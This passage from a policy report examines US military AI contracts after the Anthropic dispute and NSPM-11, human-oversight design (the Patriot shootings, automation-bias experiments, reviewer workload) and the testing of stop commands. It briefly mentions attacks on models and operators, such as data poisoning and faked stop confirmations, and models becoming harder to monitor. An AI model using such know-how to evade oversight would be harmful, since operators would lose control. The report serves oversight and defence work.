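Even the third wording is difficult to enforce. The government can ask for an amendment, or end the contract for convenience and buy elsewhere. If the supplier thinks the government has broken the term, the standard disputes clause requires it to keep working while the claim proceeds. The supplier may also never learn of a breach. Lin found that Anthropic could enforce its limits on the department only by contract and could not directly see how the department used Claude. A supplier should therefore negotiate a way to check compliance, such as a yearly certificate from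 a named official or a log that a cleared auditor may read.

### What NSPM-11 means for shut-offs, updates and refusals

President Trump issued NSPM-11 on 5 June, while both cases were pending. The memorandum names no company, but Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, found that experts had no doubt it was a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg that there was "no other interpretation". He thought the memorandum came too late to affect the two cases, but could give the administration a second attempt if it lost them.

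Section 2(c) requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without federal approval. Since the provision concerns what a company is able to do, a promise never to use a remote switch would probably not be enough. The supplier would have to remove the switch or give the government control of it.

| Feature | Probable position under section 2(c) | What the contract could provide |
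|---|---|---|
| Remote shut-off, including licence checks and account suspension | Not allowed if the supplier can act alone | Government control of the switch; no suspension during a payment dispute |
| New model version | Needs approval if behaviour changes materially | A fixed version, notice of changes, time for government tests |
| Safety filter on the supplier's servers | Tightening it could degrade the system | Filter settings treated as part of the approved version |
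| Refusals present at delivery | No later change to approve | A list of known refusals, with test prompts |
| Refusals added later | Probably a material change | Separate approval, with the reason |
| Operator's stop command | Unaffected, because the government holds it | A stop that works without the supplier's servers |

Most of this does not weaken human oversight, and may strengthen it. An operator needs to be able to stop the system, and it is safer if nobody outside the chain of command can restart it or change it unannounced. But the supplier can no longer act alone when it sees misuse. Section 2(c) prevents a company that relied on remote suspension from enforcing its policy that way.

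Urgent repairs are harder. Suppose the language model in the hypothetical Air Force targeting tool sometimes drops the word "not" when it translates intercepted messages. The supplier discovers this on a Saturday and has a correction ready by the evening. It could send the correction to a commercial customer that night, but here it needs federal approval, and the program office may be closed until Monday. The contract should name an officer who can approve an urgent change within hours, and give operators a way to switch off translation in the meantime.

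A fixed model inside the government's own network fits section 2(c) more easily than one the supplier hosts. On Lin's findings, Claude Gov was already close to meeting it, because Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. OpenAI's arrangement could need more adjustment if the company can change its cloud safety layer without asking. Anthropic had the stricter terms but seems to have had less technical control over its product than OpenAI.

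A supplier that meets section 2(c) could still be excluded under the supply-chain act. The D.C. Circuit counted restrictions that Anthropic had built into the model, and a refusal can come from training that ended months before delivery. A supplier should therefore test for refusals with realistic military prompts and disclose the results before the government accepts the product. If the government then accepts it, officials will find it harder to call a known refusal manipulation.

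Section 3(b) allows the government to terminate contracts for repeated conduct against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year. Freedberg describes the target more broadly, as any company that tries to restrict the government's use of its AI. A supplier that argues for a limit, loses and then signs would fit that description, but it would be odd to call one failed negotiation repeated conduct. Refusing to accept "any lawful use" in negotiations with two or three different agencies would be riskier.

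The waiver is for pressing needs. Freedberg gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that the National Security Agency was reportedly using despite the dispute. A year is a short time to replace a model that staff and other software depend on, so a program that receives a waiver should start testing a substitute at once. A prime contractor whose product contains the waived model needs to know when the waiver expires and who will pay for the replacement.

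### The supplier's options

A hypothetical company has a language model that summarises intelligence reports well, but its engineers don't trust it to choose targets. An Air Force program office has offered the company a contract with the "any lawful use" term.

The company could accept the term. It would lose its veto, but the program office could still require an approval step, a log and a stop command, and the company can propose all three in its bid. The law of war and the commander's responsibility still apply. Accepting also keeps the company's engineers in contact with the people who use the model, which may do more for safety than leaving the work to a less careful competitor. But the term prohibits only unlawful uses, not unreliable ones, so the model could end up doing the job the engineers warned about. The company's staff may also object. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a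 brief supporting Anthropic, even though OpenAI was signing its own agreement with the department.

The supplier could instead limit what it delivers. The specification would describe a tool for summarising reports, give test results for that task only and state that the company has not tested the model for target selection. The company would build no connection to a weapon or a targeting queue. This forbids nothing, so it should be compatible with "any lawful use", and the government would know which use had been tested. It is probably the best choice for worries about reliability. However, the government could hire somebody else to build the connection, and the company would then have a disclaimer but no control over the use. A block inside the model would be harder to get round, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it is also riskier for the company. Limiting the delivery does little to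 address an objection to surveillance, because a tool that summarises foreign reports can summarise Americans' messages equally well.

Declining the contract is the clearest course for a company that objects to the purpose. Lin treated this as a normal commercial outcome, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But refusing can be expensive for an existing supplier. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Refusing before the first sale is safer, because officials would have no installed product to call a risk.

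Finally, a supplier can sell through an integrator, which signs the government's terms and accepts the supplier's terms for the model. This suits a small company without cleared staff or a contracts department. It has a poor record of preserving stricter limits, since Claude reached the department largely this way. Anthropic's usage policy bound its partners, a remark to one of the department's vendors became evidence against Anthropic, and the act covers subcontracts. The integrator is in the worst position if it has promised the government every lawful use but its agreement with the supplier allows less. Before bidding, it should either get the supplier to accept the government's wording or write the narrower scope into its own offer. It should also test a second model that could replace the first if the department excludes it.

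## Designing the human's role so that it works

Once the government and a contractor agree that a person must control some decision, the contractor has to turn that agreement into screens, default settings, time limits and staffing levels. The published rules, including the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons, leave most of these choices open.

### Approval or supervision

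The contractor should first decide whether the system waits or goes ahead at each step if the person does nothing. It waits at steps that need approval and goes ahead at steps that a person only supervises. Approval suits serious decisions that allow time for thought, such as nominating a building as a target. Supervision suits actions that are easy to reverse, and defensive actions that would come too late if someone had to approve them.

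Most products need human approval for some actions and only monitoring for others. For example, a hypothetical Air Force tool that proposes targets could turn a second camera towards a truck while an analyst watches, since the worst likely result is wasted camera time. Linking the truck to an enemy commander's phone should need approval, because every later decision depends on that link. If the tool also asked permission to move the camera, the analyst would have to approve so many routine requests that they might approve the link without checking it.

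An approval step also needs a rule that unanswered requests expire or go to another reviewer. If the software treats a request as approved after 30 seconds without an answer, the reviewer is supervising the system rather than approving its actions, even if the contractor calls the step approval.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system offers both arrangements. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly planes. In 1992 Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode.

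During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

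Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby but stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor hit the F/A-18.

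Keeping the launchers on standby was an improvised approval step, and it failed because the order to end standby sounded like an order to prepare. An action that permits firing needs an unmistakable name. Everyone who can give the order also needs to see which mode each launcher is in.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights. The two mistaken engagements amounted to only one in 20,500 flights, but they made up 18 per cent of all engagements because real missiles were so rare. A supplier that reports only how often its software misclassifies an aircraft doesn't tell the crew how many of the alarms will be false, which is what they most need to know.

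The board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and recommended giving them more control. It also blamed weak data links between air defence units and the poor performance of the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft. An extra approval step would have done little to help a crew that still lacked the information these systems were meant to provide.

Hawley found that earlier tests had exposed the classification errors, but that information never reached operator training, which was largely rote drills. In a later test of updated software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". During the war, the Air Force went to the other extreme after the second shooting, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission,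 so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat.

### Whether people catch AI errors

Patriot's software was older and simpler than current AI, so the case is better evidence about crews than about today's models. Researchers have since tested how people respond to AI advice, looking for automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion. In 1988 its crew shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification.

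The largest of these experiments dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most.

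A changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The result suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people more suggestible than no knowledge does, which is a reason to be wary of very short training courses. It does not show how many errors a trained reviewer would miss.

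Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the public. The paper gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, because it also counts the rounds in which the advice was right.

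Military training may explain the difference, but this is unproven because the cadets were also better at the task, knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. The 8 per cent figure probably underestimates the share of errors that would get through, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm had no answer to change and apparently did not count as misled.

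The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a serious problem if it reflected true aversion. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the total number of easier rounds in which an algorithm advised them (44 per cent of five rounds for each of 236 cadets, or about 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice only confirmed the cadet's first answer. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust.

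Stronger evidence of aversion comes from two experiments for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions with a replica of a real AI targeting tool. The abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the researchers, adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. Giving participants more detail removed the difference. Greater willingness to approve strikes does not by itself show that people became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

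*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers watched video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference. The trainees had room to improve, since in one set of clips they decided wrongly far more often when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and they may have ignored all of them.

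Other studies have mixed findings on whether people trust AI too much. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* presents evidence from two experiments that people trust unreliable advice too much. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, many participants distrusted a robot adviser's morals and none described following it blindly, though people may not notice their own deference. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more experienced officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but studied what shapes their trust rather than how well they catch errors.

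The newer experiments give little support to the common assumption that military staff will approve whatever the software proposes. They are weaker evidence about long shifts, because the cadets finished in a median of 12 minutes and each Australian trainee watched 12 short clips. By contrast, the general who asked for Hawley's inquiry described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

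### What the reviewer sees

Experiments on civilian tasks offer more guidance on what the screen should show. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI assistance for human raters. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than raters with no help. Adding evidence and reasoning did not prevent this, and one such combination cut the odds of a correct answer by more than half. Assistance without a verdict caused no statistically significant loss when the AI was wrong.

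Showing people an AI's sources seems more useful than giving them a persuasive explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with a language model's help. Seeing sources made them rely less on its wrong answers and more on its right ones.

For a grave decision, the contractor could show the reviewer the original image and reports, ask for a judgment, and only then show the software's proposal. This takes longer but makes any disagreement between the reviewer and the software obvious. The contractor should test any such check with real operators, because some may make judgments less accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about AI-written plans, some with planted errors. People prompted to examine a plan's assumptions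 judged it less accurately than people with no prompt, while those given a "what if" prompt did best.

A model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker basis for review. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

Analysts can judge uncertainty more easily from a count than from a score. For example, the screen could show "In tests over open desert, 88 of 100 detections like this one were correct" instead of "0.88". If the drone is now over a town, the analyst can then see that the test result may not apply. When the software is used in conditions it wasn't tested in, the screen should show that no error rate is known.

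The West Point results suggest that people act on such information. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a "fully tested" badge could mislead people as easily as help them.

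An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposes a spoken check for strikes. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the data, and the commander acknowledges each item. This should stop people from overlooking a warning, but it does not make the confidence score any more meaningful.

### Time and workload

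Suppose the Air Force tool produces sixty recommendations an hour for three reviewers. Each reviewer gets twenty, with three minutes for each if nobody takes a break. Requiring two people to approve every recommendation doubles the number of reviews and cuts the time for each to 90 seconds. The commander in the scenario in The Cove also has 90 seconds, 30 of which go to the legal officer.

The table shows how many errors get through under different assumptions. The catch rates are illustrative, because no public study reports actual rates for this work.

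| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations per 100 | Share each reviewer catches | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, three minutes | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| One reviewer, tired or rushed | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Better model, less attentive reviewer | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| Two independent reviewers, three minutes each | 10 | 70% | 0.9 |
| Two independent reviewers, 90 seconds each | 10 | 40% | 3.6 |

With the same three staff, a second signature could do more harm than good. If halving the time for each review lowers the catch rate from 70 to 40 per cent, two rushed reviewers working independently would miss 36 per cent of errors, compared with 30 per cent for one careful reviewer. Even that 36 per cent is optimistic, because two people looking at the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistake. A second approver helps most when the unit adds staff, or reserves the step for strikes with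 a high risk to civilians, as The Cove suggests.

A better model may help less than one would expect from its accuracy figures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a supplier halves its model's errors but reviewers become less careful, the same number of errors could still get past them.

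The contractor can work out staffing from the time a proper review takes. If trials show that an analyst needs eight minutes per recommendation, reviewing sixty an hour requires eight analysts working without a break. With only three analysts, the software should release no more than 22 recommendations an hour and hold the rest. It should never approve the held recommendations automatically, and it should release the most urgent cases first so that they don't expire in the queue.

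Pilots who supervise drones have less opportunity for this kind of planning. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot choosing from targets listed in rapid succession might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly marked as a threat. The contractor could make the drone wait until the pilot has time, or limit it in advance to a kind of target that is hard to confuse with anything else.

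A limit on pace also matters when every recommendation is correct. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates the same number in two days. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. Shereshevsky fears, based on theory and not experiments, that faster targeting will weaken this restraint without anyone breaking the law.

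### Stopping, losing contact and changing the limits

A stop command is only useful if the operator has time to decide to use it. Suppose the loitering munition from earlier sections dives for 12 seconds before impact. A command takes one second to arrive, and in the last two seconds the munition can no longer turn away. That leaves the operator nine seconds. If it takes four seconds to notice a bus beside the target and three to be sure it is there, only two remain for giving the command. An operator watching four munitions at once would probably give it too late.

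The stop function should run separately from the AI model, so that a fault in the model cannot block it. The operator also needs confirmation that the system has stopped, since a button that changes colour when pressed shows only that it was pressed. Restarting should require a deliberate action by an authorised person.

"Stop" has to mean something different for each product, as do the safe response to lost contact and the authority to change limits. These are reasonable settings for four hypothetical systems:

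| System | Effect of the stop command | Response to lost contact | Who may widen the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that searches for launchers | It breaks off and flies to empty ground chosen before launch | It continues only if it can stay within the approved area and time | The commander, before launch only |
| Supervised gun that defends a base | It holds fire but keeps tracking | It holds fire until a crew member at the gun takes over | The base commander, within the approved mission |
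| Tool that proposes targets | It withdraws the proposal and alerts everyone who received it | The file stays pending | The mission commander |
| Software agent that gathers evidence | It ends the task and lists the steps already taken | It finishes any step that would be unsafe to leave half done, then pauses | An authorised officer, with a second person's agreement |

Holding fire can be dangerous too. If missiles are approaching the base and the link to the gun fails, waiting for a crew member could get people killed. The commander should decide before the mission, when there is time to consider both risks, whether the gun may fire if the link fails. The approved design has to permit that choice.

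Narrowing a limit should be easier than widening it. Any operator should be able to shrink a search area or remove a type of target immediately. Only someone more senior should be able to enlarge the area, lower the confidence threshold or switch from approval to supervision, and the software should show any such change to everyone it affects. The Patriot director might not have given his order if his screen had shown that the batteries were in automatic mode.

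### When oversight is only nominal

The strongest complaint about mandatory human review is that it can become a formality that mainly shifts blame. The supplier can cite the approval step, and the commander can blame the operator, who had little time and no practical way to check the software. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the Patriot tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unjust because, in his view, the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

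The policy at the time required "positive human control", but it did not prevent this. Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and that officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement.

A more recent example is disputed. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after checks of about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact", and Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports were probably wrong. They suggest the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the responsibility lay mainly with the people who set the rules, and extra training for operators would not have changed much.

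One way contractors can make the review more than a formality is to offer fewer decision points and make each one matter. Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode was that it was nearly all or nothing, with few places where an operator could influence an engagement. A better design might let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles inside a set zone but require approval for anything that could be an aircraft. It would still depend on the software to distinguish missiles from aircraft, which is where Patriot failed, so it would have to treat doubtful tracks as aircraft.

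Training helps if it includes cases where the software is wrong. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board called for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A contractor can build these into a simulator, but it cannot decide how long operators stay in the job. Hawley complained in 2017 that the Army still reassigned Patriot crews before they became proficient.

Seeded errors apply the same idea to daily work. The software occasionally inserts a recommendation that the supervisors know is wrong, and records whether the reviewer rejects it. Airport screeners face similar tests, with images of weapons added to X-rays of ordinary bags. Three planted cases among sixty real ones would add 5 per cent to the workload and give early warning that a shift is tired. The software must remove each planted case immediately after the reviewer's decision, so that it never reaches a commander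 or a weapon. In a fast-moving battle it is probably safest to plant no cases, and the unit should run these tests in exercises instead.

Limits on workload may be the most effective way to prevent rushed reviews and the hardest to keep, because a commander under attack will want more targets. The contractor can show when the time per review falls below the tested minimum. If the commander overrides the limit, the record should name the commander rather than the analyst who had 40 seconds for a review that takes eight minutes.

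Hawley doubts that even good training and design can make people reliable supervisors of a complex automated system, an expectation he calls unreasonable in many respects. He still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators. If trials show that operators cannot catch important errors in time, the program office should stop counting their presence as a safeguard. It can restrict where the system operates, or ask senior officials to accept the system as effectively autonomous and take responsibility for that choice.

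Reviewers also need to be free to refuse. The Cove's article ends with a reminder that officers can say no. If a unit rates its analysts by how many targets they approve in a shift, the contractor cannot remove that pressure to approve by improving the interface.

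## Testing the controls and keeping the evidence

Testing screens on real operators tells a contractor something about whether its design works, but a government reviewer who was not there needs the results in a form that can be checked. The Defense Department calls this work test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification establishes whether the product meets its specification, and validation establishes whether a product built to that specification does what the mission needs. A stop button that works within the specified two seconds passes verification, but it fails validation if the operator needs it to work within one.

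### Which test guidance is in force

Engineers use developmental testing to look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, military users try the system under realistic conditions. The main rules for operational testing of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the department had no mature procedures for testing them. It therefore covers the recognition models in the hypothetical Air Force targeting tool, but not a chatbot that summarises the target files.

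Two 2025 Department of Defense guidebooks cover developmental testing: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that guidebooks add detail to the requirements set in manuals. The autonomous systems guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it is useful for the loitering munition but was not written for the targeting tool.

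The manual and both guidebooks appear to be current. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the department's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no replacement for the AI guidebook or for the instruction that the manual implements. The test office's page, DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, still presented the manual in March. A bidder can reduce the remaining doubt by getting the version written into the contract. Section 802 of the fiscal 2026 defence act now requires defence contracts to note the version of each document they refer to. If a contract doesn't, the version in effect when the government issued the solicitation applies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

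The department's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in 2023, is a set of worksheets and tools that guide a project team from planning to logging and continuous monitoring. The manual refers testers to it for the department's five ethical principles for AI. The principle closest to human oversight is "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. There is no public sign that the department has withdrawn the toolkit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, still described Responsible AI as the department's approach in its 14 October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. But GAO noted that the January 2026 strategy had redefined Responsible AI to require models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military uses.

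The department has given this work few staff. The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO also asked ten defence organisations about one AI project each. For four projects, respondents said that no requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and for three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). Ten selected projects can't show how common these gaps are across the 378 that the department reported, but they include weapons work such as target recognition (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). A contractor can't assume that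 a program office will ask for evidence of oversight just because department policy calls for it.

In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered standard TEVV methods, including methods for verifying conformity and for sustaining high-security systems. These methods have not appeared publicly. The White House provided for publication only "where appropriate", so they may exist in classified form.

| Guidance | Covers | Status in early December 2026 |
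|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Operational testing, mainly of supervised learning | Apparently in force |
| AI-enabled systems guidebook | Developmental testing of AI | Current advice, not binding |
| Autonomous systems guidebook | Developmental testing of systems that act physically | Current advice, not binding |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | Ethical principles across a project's life | No public withdrawal |
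| NSPM-11 standard methods | TEVV for national security AI | Due for review on 3 October; no public text |

### Turning the rule into a measurable requirement

The autonomous systems guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, incomplete, subjective or untestable. The requirement "the operator can intervene" has all four faults. The loitering munition's operator needs to send a stop command at least three seconds before impact, so a testable version might be: "When a trained operator sends the stop command three seconds or more before impact, the munition turns away and flies to the chosen empty ground. The failure rate is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, in each listed radio condition."

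The contractor and the program office also need to agree in advance on what counts as a failure. The munition might turn away but miss the empty ground, or obey the command without confirming it. A camera might break halfway through a trial. If the test team decides afterwards which trials to discard, the remaining results will overstate how well the product works.

Besides the results, the reviewer will want to see the training data, trained models and training methods. Under the manual, test organisations help the program manager seek contract terms on access to these. A contractor that builds on another company's closed model may have no right to share them, so it should check before it bids.

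### How many trials are enough

If a contractor tests the stop command 299 times and sees no failures, the result supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below 1 per cent. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the probability of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a stop command that failed 1 per cent of the time or more would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time.

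One failure raises the number of trials needed to 473, the point at which the probability of seeing at most one failure first falls below 5 per cent.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The last column matters to the contractor because even a stop command that fails only once in a thousand uses would fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time. If trials are cheap, the contractor should propose the plan with 473 trials and one permitted failure.

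The contractor has to choose its test plan before starting. A contractor that plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then runs another 174 has given itself two chances to pass. A stop command with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent.

These numbers also show that meeting some contract terms proves little. The example performance standard in an earlier section requires a cancellation to take effect in 99 of 100 trials. One failure in 100 trials supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 4.7 per cent. A product that failed 2 per cent of the time would meet the standard in about two out of five 100-trial tests.

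The calculation assumes that each trial has the same chance of failure, that one trial does not affect another, that testers detect every failure, and that the trials resemble real use. Each assumption can break in the field:

- Jamming can block the command to every munition in an area at once, so failures come in clusters.
- If the contractor flies ten munitions thirty times each, it has tested only ten radios. A manufacturing fault in one radio out of fifty could easily escape notice.
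- An enemy looks for the conditions in which the command fails, whereas a test schedule samples conditions that the testers thought of.
- A total hides its parts. If only 30 of the 299 trials took place under jamming, those 30 successes support a failure rate below 9.5 per cent for jamming, not 1 per cent.

That is why the sample requirement specifies *each* radio condition, even though testing four conditions would take almost 1,200 trials. The contractor can run many of these in simulation and use live flights to check that the simulation is accurate. The manual requires the government to verify, validate and accredit simulations that supplement live data in an operational evaluation.

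### Testing the software, the operator and the link

For the recognition software, the manual separates the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers to check the finished model. The testers keep the fourth, the independent set, away from the developers. It shares no items with the other sets and includes unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. A contractor cannot prepare for that set directly, so it should hold back some of its own data until the end.

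A reviewer interested in oversight needs a model's precision and recall, because accuracy alone can make a weak model look strong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vehicles in a test set are rocket launchers, and the model flags 60 vehicles, 45 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 98 per cent, but a model that never flagged anything would reach 95 per cent. Its precision is 75 per cent, so one flag in four is wrong. Its recall is 90 per cent, so the analyst never sees five of the launchers.

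In the next test, trained operators use the complete system. Under the manual, testers assess whether the operators can predict and interpret what it does, including when it leaves its expected operating range, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. There is no standard pass mark, and the autonomous systems guidebook describes the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as not yet mature.

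The contractor should report the combined result for the operator and the munition as well as the munition's own. If the munition obeys 99 per cent of stop commands but operators notice a bus near the target in time on only 80 per cent of runs, together they prevent the strike about 79 per cent of the time. Human error rates vary with fatigue and workload, so the test needs long shifts and runs in which nothing goes wrong. It also needs enough operators, since 299 runs by only three people are weak evidence of how others would perform.

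Testers then repeat the trials with a failing radio link and an active opponent. The manual's list of attacks covers data poisoning (corrupting the data behind the model), evasion (deceiving it with misleading inputs), interrogation (querying it to learn about it) and extraction (taking information out of it). To test human oversight, the team should add attacks on the operator's side, because an enemy who can freeze the video or fake the "stopped" confirmation defeats the operator without touching the model. The department also has a newer manual on developmental cyber testing, according to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026).

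### Fielding in stages, monitoring and retesting

The Air Force tool could first run alongside the existing process, with its proposals going only to the test team, which would compare them with the targets that analysts nominate without it. A single unit could then use the tool with approval required at every important step, and other units could follow if the results remain good. The software should start taking some steps under supervision only when the records from the approval stage justify it. The early stages for the munition have to be tests and exercises, because the autonomous version cannot enter operational use before its second senior review.

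After fielding, the contractor or the unit has to watch for data drift, which occurs when real inputs move away from those used in testing. For example, snow might change how vehicles look from above. The manual makes test organisations responsible for enabling timely detection of drift and supporting automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version or safer mode. A contractor can help by keeping the last approved version installed and ready.

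Contractors also need to monitor changes in how people review the model's proposals. If analysts used to reject 10 per cent of proposals and now reject 3 per cent, the model may have improved or the analysts may be checking less carefully. Having someone else review a sample of old cases afresh can show which explanation is right.

The program manager must also set criteria for new testing after fielding. Which tests to repeat depends on what changed:

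- A new label or warning on the screen calls for new operator trials, even if no model has changed.
- A retrained recognition model has to go back to the independent data set, followed by a smaller operator trial, because people may check a better model less carefully.
- New radio software calls for the stop-command trials again.

Keeping the stop function separate from the AI model also saves much of this work. The autonomous systems guidebook lists this kind of code isolation as a method. If a new model does not change the stop code, the old 299 trials may still count, but the contractor would have to show that the new model does not overload a shared processor and delay the stop command. After ten small updates, each with only a partial retest, nobody has tested the current product as a whole, so the contract should require a full retest at intervals.

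### The decision log

Test results describe how a system behaved before the event. An investigator also needs to reconstruct a particular decision, which the proposed incident repository would require as well. The manual calls for testers to track versions of data and models, but it does not list what to record about each human decision. A useful log would contain these items:

| Record | Use to an investigator | Practical difficulty |
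|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Rerunning the same software | The supplier has to keep old versions working |
| Inputs | Judging whether the evidence supported the proposal | Often classified, and video takes up a lot of space |
| Recommendation and score | Seeing what the software proposed | The rejected alternatives matter too |
| What the person saw | Finding warnings that were hidden or late | The log must save the screen's content, not only the data behind it |
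| Decision, name and reason | Establishing who answers for it | Officers' names may be sensitive |
| Time of each step | Distinguishing an eight-minute review from a 40-second one | Clocks on different systems disagree |
| Override or changed limit | Seeing who overruled the software or widened its authority | People may avoid overriding if they expect blame |

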